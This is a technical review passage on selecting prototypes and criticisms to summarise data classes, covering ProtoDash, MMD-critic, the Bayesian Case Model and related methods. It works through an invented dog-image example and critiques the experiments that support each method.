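The gradient is again the witness function, now with weights. It is high for images that are common in the class and that the current prototypes don't account for. If no image has a positive gradient, another prototype would get weight 0, so the search can stop. Step 3 is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly at this size.

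On the invented class, the gradients start at the averages 0.562, 0.202 and 0.042, so ProtoDash first selects an image from A and gives it weight 0.562. The gradient for another image from A is now 0.562 − 0.8 × 0.562 = 0.112, which is less than the 0.202 for an image from B, so ProtoDash selects an image from B next and gives it weight 0.202. These two weighted images reduce MMD² to 0.089, compared with 0.182 for the two images MMD-critic selects.

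| Pick | Gradient in A | Gradient in B | Gradient in C | Takes | Total weight of A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.202 | 0.042 | A | 0.562, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.112 | 0.202 | 0.042 | B | 0.562, 0.202, 0 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.040 | 0.042 | A | 0.624, 0.202, 0 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.042 | A | 0.648, 0.202, 0 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.042 | A | 0.661, 0.202, 0 |
| 6 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.042 | C | 0.661, 0.202, 0.042 |

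ProtoDash first picks a costumed dog on its sixth pick, three picks earlier than MMD-critic. Its weights don't have to sum to 1, and after six picks they sum to 0.905. Dividing by this total gives 73 per cent for A, 22 for B and 5 for C, close to the real shares. Gurumoorthy and colleagues mention requiring the weights to sum to 1 as a possible extension, and Pronzato shows that finding such weights is also a quadratic programme.

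The weight of a single prototype can be misleading, though. The four images from A share the group's weight, so each has only 0.165, while the single image from B has 0.202, the largest weight of the six. A reader who compared the weights one by one would conclude that the indoor dog is the most typical picture in a class where 70 per cent of the dogs are outdoors. To interpret the weights correctly, one has to add up those of similar prototypes, and with real images nobody has marked which prototypes belong together.

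The paper also recommends choosing two or three times as many prototypes as needed, then keeping those with the largest weights. Here, choosing six images and keeping three leaves one from B and two from A, and again excludes the costumed dogs.

### A faster pick and a weaker guarantee

Gurumoorthy and colleagues also describe ProtoGreedy, which recomputes all the weights for each candidate and picks the one that raises the objective most. ProtoDash uses the gradient as a shortcut, so it solves the weight problem once per pick instead of once per candidate. Gurumoorthy and colleagues describe the two methods as virtually indistinguishable in practice.

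ProtoGreedy and ProtoDash also reach nearly the same objective value on the invented class. With six prototypes, ProtoGreedy takes four images from A and two from B, the best possible six, and ProtoDash reaches 99.3 per cent of its value. For someone who doesn't know the class, the most important difference is that ProtoDash's six include a costumed dog, while ProtoGreedy picks its first only at the tenth step. ProtoDash's gradient rule ignores how much the weights of the existing prototypes can adjust when a similar image is added. It therefore undervalues further images from A, which in this example happens to favour the rare group.

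Free weights cost the objective its submodularity in general, but they also remove the requirement that similarities be tiny. The objective is still weakly submodular, which means that the gains from adding images one at a time to a selection amount to at least some fixed fraction γ of the gain from adding them all together. (This γ has nothing to do with the constant in the Gaussian kernel.) For ProtoGreedy the guarantee is then 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value. For ProtoDash it is

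1 − e^(−3cγ/4C).

When every image has similarity 1 to itself, C can be set to 1 in the proof, and γ is at least c. The smallest eigenvalue of the table of similarities can be used as c. It is 1 if all the images are unrelated and 0 if two of them are duplicates.

In the invented class the smallest eigenvalue is 0.2. With γ at its lower limit of 0.2, the exponent is −0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.03, and the guarantee is about 3 per cent of the best value. Returns diminish in this example, so γ is 1 and the guarantee rises to 14 per cent, still far below the 99.3 per cent that the algorithm achieves. A single pair of duplicate photographs would reduce the guarantee to zero, whether or not the algorithm chose them. As long as the images are distinct, the proof guarantees the shortcut some positive fraction of the best value, but that fraction is close to zero for a collection with many near-duplicates,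 such as a class with tight clusters under a good embedding.

### Choosing from one collection to represent another

The formula for l(w) does not require the prototypes to come from the class they represent. μⱼ can be the average similarity of a candidate from one collection to the images of another, provided that both have the same features. Suppose the candidates are the 100 images of the invented class and the target is a new set of 100 photographs, of which 20 are like A and 80 like C. The starting gradients are 0.16 for A, 0 for B and 0.64 for C. ProtoDash selects a costumed dog with weight 0.64, then an outdoor dog with weight 0.16, and the indoor dogs never get a positive gradient. The prototypes show which part of the old collection resembles the new one.

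Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this ability on three kinds of data, always with a Gaussian kernel whose width they chose by cross-validation.

The retail data covered about 80 million online customers of a large retailer over 2015 and 2016, of whom around 2 million belonged to its loyalty scheme. The researchers trained models on the 2016 data to predict how much a customer spends. They tested them on the 2015 data of 9,878 regular customers who joined the scheme in 2016. Each training set included all the loyalty members plus about 1.5 million regular customers chosen by the method being tested. ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy chose the regular customers who best represented the loyalty group. Models trained on their selections had clearly lower prediction error than every competitor, including a model trained on all the customers. Their error was less than half that of a version of MMD-critic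 that the researchers had adapted to choose examples from one group to represent another. ProtoDash was also over three times as fast as ProtoGreedy.

The experiment mostly demonstrates a way to reweight training data, since a selection of 1.5 million people is too large to be a summary. The list of the 100 prototypes with the largest weights, which the researchers showed to the retailer's experts, is closer to one. The experts said that 83 of those customers became loyalty members in 2017, which is impressive compared with 9,878 among nearly 80 million the previous year. But the weighted averages for the whole selected group were in the top 1 per cent of regular customers for visits and the top 2 per cent for spending. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 most frequent visitors joined, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the method.

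The researchers ran the digit experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They drew 1,500 images as candidates and formed target sets of 5,420 images each. Every digit made up about 10 per cent of the unskewed sets, while in each skewed set one digit made up 30, 50, 70, 90 or 100 per cent. Each method chose 200 prototypes, and a nearest-prototype classifier used them to label the target images.

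On the unskewed targets, k-medoids did slightly better than ProtoDash. As the skew grew, the accuracy of ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy rose sharply, while the accuracy of k-medoids and MMD-critic hardly changed. At 100 per cent skew, almost all the prototypes that ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy picked were of the target digit.

The comparison favors ProtoDash, which saw the target images, though without labels, while K-medoids and the original MMD-critic chose their prototypes without seeing them. If the target consists entirely of 3s and all 200 prototypes are 3s, the classifier makes no mistakes, however badly the prototypes represent the ways people write 3s. The experiment shows that ProtoDash can match its prototypes to the contents of a new collection. For summarizing one class with its own images, the unskewed result is more informative, and there the older method had a small edge. The adapted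 MMD-critic, which did see the target images, performed better than the original but worse than ProtoDash.

In the same experiment, the researchers used each method to summarize a single digit with images of that digit. They preferred the three highest-weighted 8s from their own method, ProtoDash, which had no broken curves, to MMD-critic's, two of which had broken curves. They judged the images themselves, and smooth 8s are a better summary only if most people write them that way.

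The health data came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which sends dozens of questionnaires to thousands of people. A public-health expert wanted to know which questionnaires could stand in for others, so that people might fill in fewer. The researchers used 40 of the 43 questionnaires from 2013 and 2014 and chose ten prototypes from each. For every questionnaire, they ranked the other 39 by how well their prototypes represented it, then ranked all 40 by average position. The expert had listed the ten questionnaires he considered most important, and the top ten from ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy overlapped with his list more than the top ten from any other method.

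The questionnaire that best represented Income was Early Childhood, followed by Occupation. The expert linked this to research on declining social mobility, and the paper's introduction describes the finding as "Early Childhood most affects Income". The method can't support that causal claim, because it compares distributions of answers under a kernel, and two sets of answers can be similar without one causing the other. The researchers also looked for supporting studies after they had seen the rankings, and among 40 rankings of 39 questionnaires, some will agree with a published study by chance.

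### Matching by transport instead

The MMD compares averages, which may not show which image goes with which prototype. In *SPOT*, Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2021) criticize both MMD-critic and ProtoDash for this and propose optimal transport, which measures the effort needed to move one distribution onto another. Their method assigns each image in the class to its most similar prototype and scores a selection by the average similarity between the images and their assigned prototypes. A prototype's weight is the share of the class assigned to it. K-medoids is a special case, with the assigned counts as weights.

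This score is monotone and submodular for any non-negative similarities, so the 63 per cent guarantee holds for kernels used in practice. *UniPROT* (2026) proves the same guarantee for a variant in which all prototypes count equally. On the invented class, the greedy search for the transport score picks one image each from groups A, B and C and weights them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, exactly the groups' shares. A second image from A would add only 0.002 to the score, while the first costumed dog adds 0.042.

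That is the better summary for a reader who will look at three pictures. But like k-medoids, it would leave out the costumed dogs if A consisted of two slightly different halves.

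## Prototypes inferred together with clusters: the Bayesian Case Model

K-medoids, set cover and MMD-critic all need a similarity measure in advance, and that measure treats every feature the same way throughout the collection. The Bayesian Case Model, which Kim and colleagues published two years before MMD-critic, instead describes each cluster by one real case and the few features that matter for that cluster.

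In a collection of recipes, for example, the model found a cluster whose prototype was "Generic chili recipe". It marked three of the recipe's ten ingredients, beer, chili powder and tomato, as the ones that define the cluster. A recipe without the prototype's garlic or cumin can still belong to the cluster. Kim and colleagues call the marked features the cluster's subspace. They compare the idea to following the advice of someone who likes the same horror films as you, whatever that person thinks of cartoons.

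### How the model generates a case

The model assumes that the data were generated by a process with chance at every step. Recipes don't actually arise this way, but the assumption lets one reason backwards from the data to the clusters. The user first chooses the number of clusters, S, and the process then runs as follows.

1. For each cluster s, pick one case from the collection at random. This is the prototype, p_s.
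2. For each feature j, toss a coin that lands heads with probability q. If it lands heads, the feature is important for the cluster (ω_sj = 1). Otherwise it isn't (ω_sj = 0).
3. Give every possible value v of feature j a score,

   g(v) = λ(1 + c × 1[ω_sj = 1 and p_sj = v]),

   where the square bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise. Every value scores λ, except that the prototype's own value on an important feature scores λ(1 + c).
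4. Draw the cluster's percentages for the values of feature j, φ_sj, from a Dirichlet distribution with these scores. Percentages drawn from a Dirichlet distribution are on average proportional to the scores, and they vary less when the scores are large.
5. For each case i, draw mixture weights π_i, which are the shares of the S clusters in that case. They come from another Dirichlet distribution, with parameter α.
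6. For each feature of case i, draw a cluster according to π_i, and then draw the feature's value from that cluster's percentages.

Suppose the feature is colour, with values red, blue and yellow, and the prototype is red. Kim and colleagues used λ = 1 and c = 50 in their experiments. If colour is important, the scores are 51, 1 and 1, so on average 96 per cent of the colours drawn from the cluster are red. If colour is unimportant, the scores are 1, 1 and 1, and each colour makes up a third on average. Kim and colleagues describe the second case as a roughly uniform distribution, but with λ = 1 that is true only of the average. Every split among the three colours is equally likely, so a cluster can be mostly blue even when colour is unimportant for it.

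The parameter α determines how mixed the cases are. Nearly all of a case's features come from one cluster when α = 0.01, but a case often combines features from several clusters when α = 1.

### Working backwards from the data

In practice, only the cases are known, and the computer has to find clusters, prototypes and subspaces that could plausibly have produced them. There are too many combinations to check, so Kim and colleagues use collapsed Gibbs sampling. "Collapsed" means that the algorithm works with counts instead of estimating the percentages φ and the weights π. It starts from a rough assignment of features to clusters, then revises one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed.

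To revise which cluster the beer in a recipe belongs to, for example, the algorithm gives each cluster a probability that is the product of two factors. The first is larger if more of the recipe's other features are in that cluster. The second is larger if beer is common there, or if the prototype contains beer and beer is important. The algorithm then draws a cluster at random with these probabilities. It revises the importance of each feature and the choice of each prototype in the same way, and repeats the whole round many times (1,000 times in the accuracy tests). Because it draws at random instead of always taking the most likely option, it can move away from a poor start. However, Kim (2015) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, that Gibbs sampling guarantees the right answer only after infinitely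 many rounds, so in practice people check whether the values have settled.

The invented class of 100 images shows what makes a feature important. The model needs features instead of similarities, so suppose we record two for each image, the place (outdoors or indoors) and the costume (yes or no). Suppose also that three of the five costumed dogs in C are outdoors and two are indoors, and that the model, with S = 3, has found the clusters A, B and C. With q = 0.8, λ = 1 and c = 50, the odds that each feature is important are as follows.

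| Cluster | Feature | Members that share the prototype's value | Odds that the feature is important |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Place | 70 of 70 | 120 to 1 |
| A | Costume | 70 of 70 | 120 to 1 |
| B | Place | 25 of 25 | 70 to 1 |
| B | Costume | 25 of 25 | 70 to 1 |
| C | Place | 3 of 5 | 1 to 7 |
| C | Costume | 5 of 5 | 22 to 1 |

The summary of C would therefore be a picture of a dog in costume, with a note that the costume matters and the place doesn't. Without the note, someone who saw a costumed dog on a lawn might think the lawn mattered too.

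The table also shows that a feature counts as important if nearly all members of the cluster share the prototype's value, whether or not other clusters share it too. Not wearing a costume is important for both A and B, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues saw something similar with handwritten digits. In early rounds, the subspaces contained pixels near the border, which are blank in most digits. In later rounds, they included more distinctive pixels, such as the blank area on the left of a 7, where a 9 would have its loop. But the rule doesn't remove a feature just because every cluster has it. In the chili cluster, the model marked beer but not meat, which many people would name first, so the subspace isn't a reliable guide to what is essential to chili.

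### Smiley faces and topics

Kim and colleagues compare their model with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a widely used method for finding topics in documents. LDA also treats each case as a mixture of clusters, but describes each cluster only by probabilities. In a topic about cooking, "oil" might have a probability of 3 per cent and "salt" 2 per cent.

The Bayesian Case Model paper compares the model with LDA on 240 generated smiley faces in three clusters, each defined by two features. In one cluster, the faces were green and square, while the eyes and mouth could be anything. Both models found the same two main features for every cluster. For the green squares, LDA's output was a list of values with the probabilities 0.26, 0.23 and 0.12, while the Bayesian Case Model's output was a picture of one green, square face, with a note that colour and shape are important. The picture is easier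 to understand. However, the faces were generated by the process the Bayesian Case Model assumes, so the example shows that inference works when the data fit that assumption, but not that real collections fit it.

Kim and colleagues also argue that LDA's independence assumption is too strong, since it could easily produce a face whose eyes and nose overlap, whereas their model mostly copies the important features of a real face. This is an advantage, but a limited one, because the Bayesian Case Model also draws each feature independently once a cluster's percentages are fixed. The important features fit together only because their most probable values all come from one prototype, and nothing makes the unimportant features fit together.

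### Accuracy on digits and newsgroups

Kim and colleagues tested accuracy on two standard collections. They drew 10 to 70 images of each digit from the handwritten digit collection, with 256 pixels per image in seven shades of grey, and set S = 10. For 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, they drew 100 to 450 documents per class and set S = 4. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict the labels from the clusters that each model had learned.

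On samples of the same size, the Bayesian Case Model was more accurate than LDA. It reached 77 per cent with 700 digits, while LDA reached 76 per cent with the full set. In her thesis, Kim summarizes the accuracy results as "76% versus 77% on average". If these are the same two figures, LDA had more data, so the comparison understates the model's advantage.

Because the two models share the same mixture structure, comparing them is a good way to test whether prototypes and subspaces make the clusters worse. They didn't, and may have improved the clusters. The comparison tells us little about whether the prototypes represent the digits, because the support vector machine doesn't use them. An accuracy of 77 per cent is also not high for digits. In Bien and Tibshirani's experiment, copying the label of the nearest training image was right 97 per cent of the time, although with ten times as many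 training images.

A second test measured the prototypes more directly. Kim and colleagues gave every case the label of its cluster's prototype and counted how often that label was correct. On the digits, according to the thesis, it was correct about 70 per cent of the time, so a person who took each prototype to stand for its cluster would have been wrong about roughly three digits in ten.

Even the 70 per cent figure may overstate how well the algorithm would do on a collection nobody had labelled. Kim and colleagues write that both models started from labels, half of which "were incorrect and randomly mixed". If the other half were correct, the algorithm began with many of the right labels. The comparison with LDA is still fair, because LDA started the same way.

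### Limits of one case and a few features

The user has to choose the number of clusters, S, and a wrong choice can merge two groups or split one. Kim and colleagues say that a more flexible mixture model could infer S, but they don't build one. They varied q, λ and c and report that the results aren't very sensitive to them, but they didn't test S, which can matter a lot. In *Bayesian Patchworks*, Moghaddass and Rudin (2018) applied the Bayesian Case Model to 274 patients, some with heart disease, and trained a classifier on its mixture weights. With α = 0.01, accuracy was 80 per cent with four clusters and 63 per cent with eight. With α = 1, it fell only from 82 to 78 per cent.

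The features must be discrete, so someone has to cut continuous ones into bands. Moghaddass and Rudin sorted the patients into three age groups, with limits at 45 and 55, so the model treats 44 as the same as 20 but different from 46. Kim and colleagues suggest changing g so that it also rewards values within a fixed distance of the prototype's. That would remove the need for bands, but a subspace is useful to a reader only if its features have a meaning, as "beer" and "tomato" do. If the features were the 2,048 numbers of a photograph's embedding, the model could mark numbers 17 and 803 as important, but a reader would not know what to look for in the picture.

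Ties between prototypes are also a problem. When several cases represent a cluster equally well, the model shows an arbitrary one. Kim and colleagues mention this in passing, but their formula makes ties likely because a prototype affects the scores only through its values on the important features. Any recipe that matches the prototype on those features would be an equally good prototype, whatever its other ingredients. In the invented class, any of the five costumed dogs could represent C. The reader then sees a whole image, even though most of its details had no influence on its selection. K-medoids seldom has this problem because it compares cases on all their features.

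Clusters are harder to describe when a case can mix prototypes. The model can realistically represent a horror fan who also likes action films by taking some features from one prototype and some from another, but a summary with one prototype per cluster suggests that every case belongs to a single cluster. Moghaddass and Rudin show a heart patient under the model with α = 1 and four prototypes. The patient's similarities to the prototypes were 0.54, 0.31, 0.15 and 0, corresponding to 7, 4, 2 and none of the 13 features. The prototype with similarity 0.15 had the opposite diagnosis. Setting α to 0.01 gives each patient a single prototype, but this patient's prototype matched them on only 5 of the 13 features.

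The model also doesn't identify criticisms, the cases that fit badly. It outputs only a case and a subspace for each cluster. One could use the model's probabilities to find cases whose values are unlikely in every cluster, but Kim and colleagues don't.

### Letting people correct the clusters

A collection can often be grouped in several ways that fit equally well. For example, programming exercises could be grouped by the method the student used or by the quality of the variable names, and a teacher may care about only one. *iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) makes the Bayesian Case Model interactive so that users can change the clusters by clicking. They can make any case a prototype, or mark a feature as important or unimportant, and then have to state how confident they are.

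If the user is "somewhat confident" that a feature is important to a cluster, the program raises the prior probability q for that feature in that cluster and samples again. The data can still overrule the user, in which case the program displays a message explaining the disagreement. If the user is "very confident", the program sets the feature's importance to what the user said and re-infers only the cluster assignments. To speed this up, it first moves every matching value of that feature into the user's cluster and assigns the rest at random, so that sampling starts near the grouping the user wants.

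In an experiment, 24 people worked with simple shapes that differed in two or three features, such as colour and pattern. The researchers designed the sets so that several groupings were equally good. Each person said how they wanted to group the shapes, rated the ordinary model's grouping, changed it with the interactive model, and rated the result. In all eight conditions, the final grouping matched their wishes significantly better than the ordinary model's, as expected, because the ordinary model had no information about what they wanted. The experiment shows that the controls work, but not that the resulting clusters or prototypes are better in any other way.

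The reported statistics are also odd. They are all about 6.1, from a paired test that can't give more than about 4.9 with 24 pairs. The analysis can't have been quite the one described, though the effect was probably large anyway.

Kim and colleagues also had three teachers of introductory Python courses use the program to group students' solutions and write feedback. The teachers said they could give feedback on more submissions than with a plain list, and one liked having three prototypes to start from "instead of endless stream". But a single outlier in a cluster confused them, and they wanted features such as code structure instead of keywords.

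If the teacher has promoted a solution to be a prototype, its place in the summary reflects the teacher's interests as well as the data. This suits grading a hundred exercises, but someone who wants to find out what a class is like should see the clusters before anyone edits them.

### Neighbours instead of prototypes

Moghaddass and Rudin built *Bayesian Patchworks* for doctors, who often compare a patient with patients they have treated before. Like the Bayesian Case Model, which Rudin also co-wrote, it treats only some features of a past case as relevant, but it has no clusters. The model selects neighbours for each new patient from a pool of past patients, and selects the relevant features separately for each neighbour. A hip injury can link the patient to one past case and a heart condition to another. The neighbours vote on the value of each feature and on the diagnosis.

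Moghaddass and Rudin object that the Bayesian Case Model can compare a new patient only with the few prototypes it has learned, and that each feature has to come from only one of them. They also argue that set cover keeps so many prototypes because it compares whole cases instead of their important parts. That may well be part of the reason, although Bien and Tibshirani's tiny penalty per prototype would lead to many prototypes anyway.

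The gain in accuracy was small. On the heart patients, the better version of *Bayesian Patchworks* reached 84 per cent and the best setting of the Bayesian Case Model reached 82. On 162 breast-cancer patients, the figures were 79 and 77. On a third data set, about diabetes patients' readmission to hospital, the Bayesian Case Model did better, with 77.3 per cent against 75.4, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) beat both with 83.1. Moghaddass and Rudin argue only that their model predicts about as well as other methods and is easier to interpret.

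For a single patient that is plausible, but the model no longer summarizes a class. It has no short list of cases that represent heart disease in general, and its first experiments used 80 randomly chosen past patients. Moghaddass and Rudin themselves say the model may be the wrong approach for policy decisions that depend on subpopulations.

### Several patterns for one class

In *ProToMEx*, by contrast, Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026) start from a trained classifier and aim to describe a whole class. They argue that a classifier can assign the same label for several separate reasons. It might refuse a loan because the applicant has a low income and high debt, or because their employment has been unstable, and a single ranking of features would mix the two reasons together.

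Their method collects cases, labels them with the classifier, and turns each case into a short artificial document. Each word stands for a range of one feature, such as an income within certain limits, and appears more often if that range is common among cases with the same label. The label itself is also a word. The method then runs LDA on the documents, and the patterns for a class are the topics in which its label is prominent. Because the labels come from the classifier, the patterns describe the classes it learned, whereas the Bayesian Case Model uses only the data.

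Georgara and colleagues tested this on artificial data generated from known patterns. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the true patterns and the topics found ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. With ten features and two labels, it fell from 0.82 for 4 patterns to 0.66 for 10 and 0.62 for 20. The topics tended to contain the true patterns along with features that had played no part in generating the cases. It is hard to tell where the errors arose, because the test compares the topics with the patterns in the data. If the classifier had failed to learn a pattern, an accurate description of the classifier would have left it out too.

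*ProToMEx* calls each topic a "prototypical instance profile", but a topic is a list of feature ranges with probabilities and may not match any real case. Kim and colleagues wanted to replace this kind of output, so they showed a whole recipe instead of LDA's list of ingredients. In their experiment, people sorted dishes more accurately with the prototypes than with LDA's lists. Georgara and colleagues haven't yet tested their patterns on people and name user studies as the next step.

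## Criticisms: what counts as an atypical example

Unlike the Bayesian Case Model, MMD-critic picks criticisms as well as prototypes. Readers have understood "criticism" in at least four ways, and a rule that finds one kind of atypical case can miss the others.

### Four kinds of atypical case

Take the invented class of 100 dogs, with one outdoor dog and one indoor dog as the only prototypes.

Mismatched cases are pictures of a kind that the prototypes under-represent or over-represent. They can look quite ordinary, as outdoor and indoor dogs do. The prototypes under-represent outdoor dogs, which make up 70 per cent of the class but only half of the prototypes. They over-represent indoor dogs, which make up 25 per cent of the class and the other half of the prototypes.

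Distant cases resemble none of the prototypes. The five costumed dogs are distant, and they would be just as distant if there were only one of them or five hundred.

Mispredicted cases are those a trained classifier labels wrongly. The costumed dogs may not be mispredicted, since a classifier can learn to recognize dogs in costumes too. An outdoor dog that looks much like the outdoor prototype could be mispredicted if the classifier labels it a setter.

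Borderline cases lie so near the edge of the learned class that a small change to the picture would change the classifier's label. A classifier may label most of these cases correctly. It can also be confidently wrong about a picture far from any edge, so mispredicted cases aren't always borderline.

MMD-critic picks criticisms without using a classifier, so it finds mispredicted or borderline cases only by chance. One referee of Kim and colleagues' paper called criticisms "negative examples" and pointed to psychology research on how people learn a concept from examples and non-examples. That reading could badly mislead people, because a criticism of the spaniel class is a picture labelled "spaniel", whereas a non-example would be a picture of something else, such as a setter. Someone who took a spaniel in a costume for a non-spaniel would learn the opposite of what the picture is meant to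 teach.

In their slides for a talk on the paper, Kim and colleagues call prototypes the majority and criticisms the minority, but they also define criticisms as the points where the distributions of the prototypes and the data differ most. The definition is the accurate description. With one outdoor and one indoor prototype, the outdoor dogs are one of the places where the two distributions differ most, even though they are a large majority of the data.

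### Criticizing a model

The term "criticism" comes from statistics, where people criticize a model of how the data arose. *Posterior Predictive Checks*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton, quotes the statistician George Box, who wrote in 1980 of the "criticism of an entertained model in light of current data". The usual procedure is to fit the model, generate artificial data from it, and compare a chosen quantity, such as the largest value, in the artificial and real data. A large difference is evidence against the model.

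This procedure can miss errors that the chosen quantity doesn't measure. For example, checking the largest value won't reveal that the model puts too many cases in the middle. In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (2015), Lloyd and Ghahramani search by computer through a large family of quantities for the one that differs most between the model and the data. This quantity, the witness function, has a value for every possible case, so it also shows where the model goes wrong.

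Kim and colleagues adapted this method by replacing the model with the prototypes. The referee who thought that criticisms are cases on which "a model performs badly" was therefore right about the earlier method. In MMD-critic, however, the only model being criticized is the small set of prototypes, treated as a description of the data.

### The witness function

The search for the most revealing quantity has an exact solution. Call a candidate quantity h, a function that gives each image a number. The maximum mean discrepancy is also the largest value of

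(average of h over the class) − (average of h over the prototypes)

that any h of size at most 1 can reach. The limit on size is necessary because otherwise one could multiply h by a thousand and get a difference a thousand times as large. The kernel defines what size means, and under a Gaussian kernel the limit also rules out functions that jump between very similar images. The solution then takes four steps.

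1. The kernel comes with an inner product ⟨ , ⟩ between functions, which works like the dot product of two arrows. It has the property that h(x) = ⟨h, k(·, x)⟩, where k(·, x) is the function that gives each image's similarity to x.
2. Inner products can be averaged like ordinary numbers. The average of h over the class is therefore ⟨h, μ⟩, where μ(x) is the average similarity of x to the class. The average of h over the prototypes is ⟨h, ν⟩, where ν(x) is the average similarity of x to the prototypes.
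3. The difference between the two averages is ⟨h, μ − ν⟩.
4. Among all arrows of length 1, the one that points in the same direction as a given arrow has the largest dot product with it. The best h is therefore μ − ν, scaled to size 1.

Without the scaling, this is the familiar difference between average similarities:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ_{s∈S} k(x, s).

Each of the two averages is a kernel density estimate, a kind of smoothed histogram that is high where cases are crowded, so f is the density of the data minus the density of the prototypes. The table below gives the values of f for the invented class with one prototype from A and one from B, leaving out the two prototypes.

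| Group | Average similarity to the class | Average similarity to the prototypes | Witness f | Distance to nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.562 | 0.4 | 0.162 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.202 | 0.4 | −0.198 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.042 | 0 | 0.042 | 1 |

f averages 0.064 over the class, including the prototypes, and −0.118 over the prototypes alone. The difference, 0.182, is the MMD² that MMD-critic reached with two prototypes.

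The costumed dogs have by far the largest distance and by far the smallest witness value. The reason is visible if one rewrites f for this example as

0.8 × (share of the class − share of the prototypes) + 0.002.

A group that the prototypes leave out entirely can score at most 0.8 times its share of the class, plus 0.002. For the costumed dogs, the maximum is 0.042, however badly the prototypes describe them.

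### What the witness function finds

Lloyd and Ghahramani tried their method on 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light, two of which lie far from the rest. A normal distribution (a bell curve) fitted to all 66 has to be wide to accommodate those two, so it put too little weight in the centre and too much on either side, as the witness function showed. When they refitted the curve without the two outliers, it described the outliers very poorly, but the test no longer detected a discrepancy, with a p-value of about 0.5. They conclude that the method finds "dense" discrepancies, which involve many cases, and detects outliers only if the outliers have distorted the fit.

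They argue that this is not a failure, because a test that reacts to every kind of departure would rarely have enough data to establish any of them. That is a good argument about a statistical test, but a person choosing pictures for a summary isn't testing a hypothesis and may well want to see the two strange measurements.

*Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) gives the same property in a formula. It considers a collection in which a small share ε of the cases comes from an unusual source S and the rest from the ordinary background B, and it divides the MMD between collection and background among the individual cases. On average, a case from S scores higher than a background case by

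(2ε/m) × MMD²(S, B),

where m is the number of cases in the collection. If the unusual source becomes half as common, each of its members stands out half as much, although none of them has become any less strange. The paper concludes that the score measures a coherent departure from the background, "not isolated improbability".

Lloyd and Ghahramani also used the witness function on images, which is closer to what MMD-critic does. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of neural network that can generate data, on handwritten digits, and compared 3,000 generated images with real ones, digit by digit. They showed the images at the extremes of the witness function instead of plotting it. The images the network generated too often included mistakes. To check that these weren't specific to one network, they trained 1,500 networks and took one image from each. They found the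 same sort of error, such as a 0 among the images that were supposed to be 7s. A deeper network mostly avoided these mistakes but produced "ghosted" digits, which faded in and out. There was no ghosting in the images it generated too rarely.

They displayed the over-represented and the under-represented images separately, since the two answer different questions. MMD-critic merges them.

### How MMD-critic picks criticisms

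MMD-critic looks for a set C of at most c cases, none of them prototypes, that makes

Σ_{x∈C} |f(x)| + log det K_C

as large as possible. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a case can become a criticism because the prototypes under-represent its kind or because they over-represent it. K_C is the table of similarities among the chosen criticisms, and the logarithm of its determinant rewards variety. For two criticisms with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Its logarithm is 0 if they are unrelated, −0.29 if s = 0.5, −1.02 if s = 0.8, and −3.9 if s = 0.99. Two identical pictures would cost an infinite amount, so the search never picks both.

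A greedy search adds one criticism at a time. With the same two prototypes, each further image from a group would change the total by these amounts:

| Pick | From A | From B | From C | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.198 | 0.042 | B |
| 2 | 0.162 | −0.824 | 0.042 | A |
| 3 | −0.860 | −0.824 | 0.042 | C |
| 4 | −0.860 | −0.824 | −0.980 | none improves |

The first criticism is an indoor dog, because the prototypes include too many indoor dogs. The second is an outdoor dog. These two would puzzle a reader who expects criticisms to be unusual, since each closely resembles a prototype. The diversity term doesn't prevent this because it compares criticisms only with one another. The third criticism is a costumed dog, which is selected only because of the diversity term.

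In slides on the paper, Jitkrittum asks what would happen without that term. In this example, the search would select the other 24 indoor dogs, then the other 69 outdoor dogs, and would not reach a costumed dog until its 94th criticism.

The diversity term may be too strong. The witness values in this example never exceed 0.2 in absolute value, while the diversity term can fall without limit, and the formula has no constant to balance the two. A candidate with similarity 0.5 to an existing criticism loses 0.29, more than any image in the class could gain from its witness value. After the first pick, the search therefore mostly selects images unlike the criticisms already chosen.

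Kim and colleagues point out that the objective remains submodular with the diversity term. However, the 63 per cent guarantee does not apply, because it also requires a monotone score and the fourth pick lowers the score by at least 0.824.

Adding prototypes changes which group supplies the first criticism. Of MMD-critic's first eight prototypes, six are from A, two from B and none from C, the costumed dogs. The witness values are then −0.038 for A, 0.002 for B and 0.042 for C, so the first criticism is a costumed dog. The ninth prototype is a costumed dog, which makes costumed dogs a ninth of the prototypes but only a twentieth of the class. The witness value for C becomes −0.047, again the largest in absolute value, so the first criticism is another costumed dog.

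A reader of the two summaries would see the same kind of picture marked as a criticism in both, once because the prototypes included none of that kind and once because they included too many. MMD-critic could avoid this confusion by showing the sign of f next to each criticism, as Lloyd and Ghahramani did in effect by showing the two extremes separately.

### A lone outlier

If the class also contained a picture of a cat mislabelled as a dog, with similarity 0 to all the others, the cat's average similarity to the class would come only from itself. Its witness value would be 1/n, or about 0.01 here and 0.0001 in a class of 10,000 images. The witness function alone would rank the cat after every image in A, B and C.

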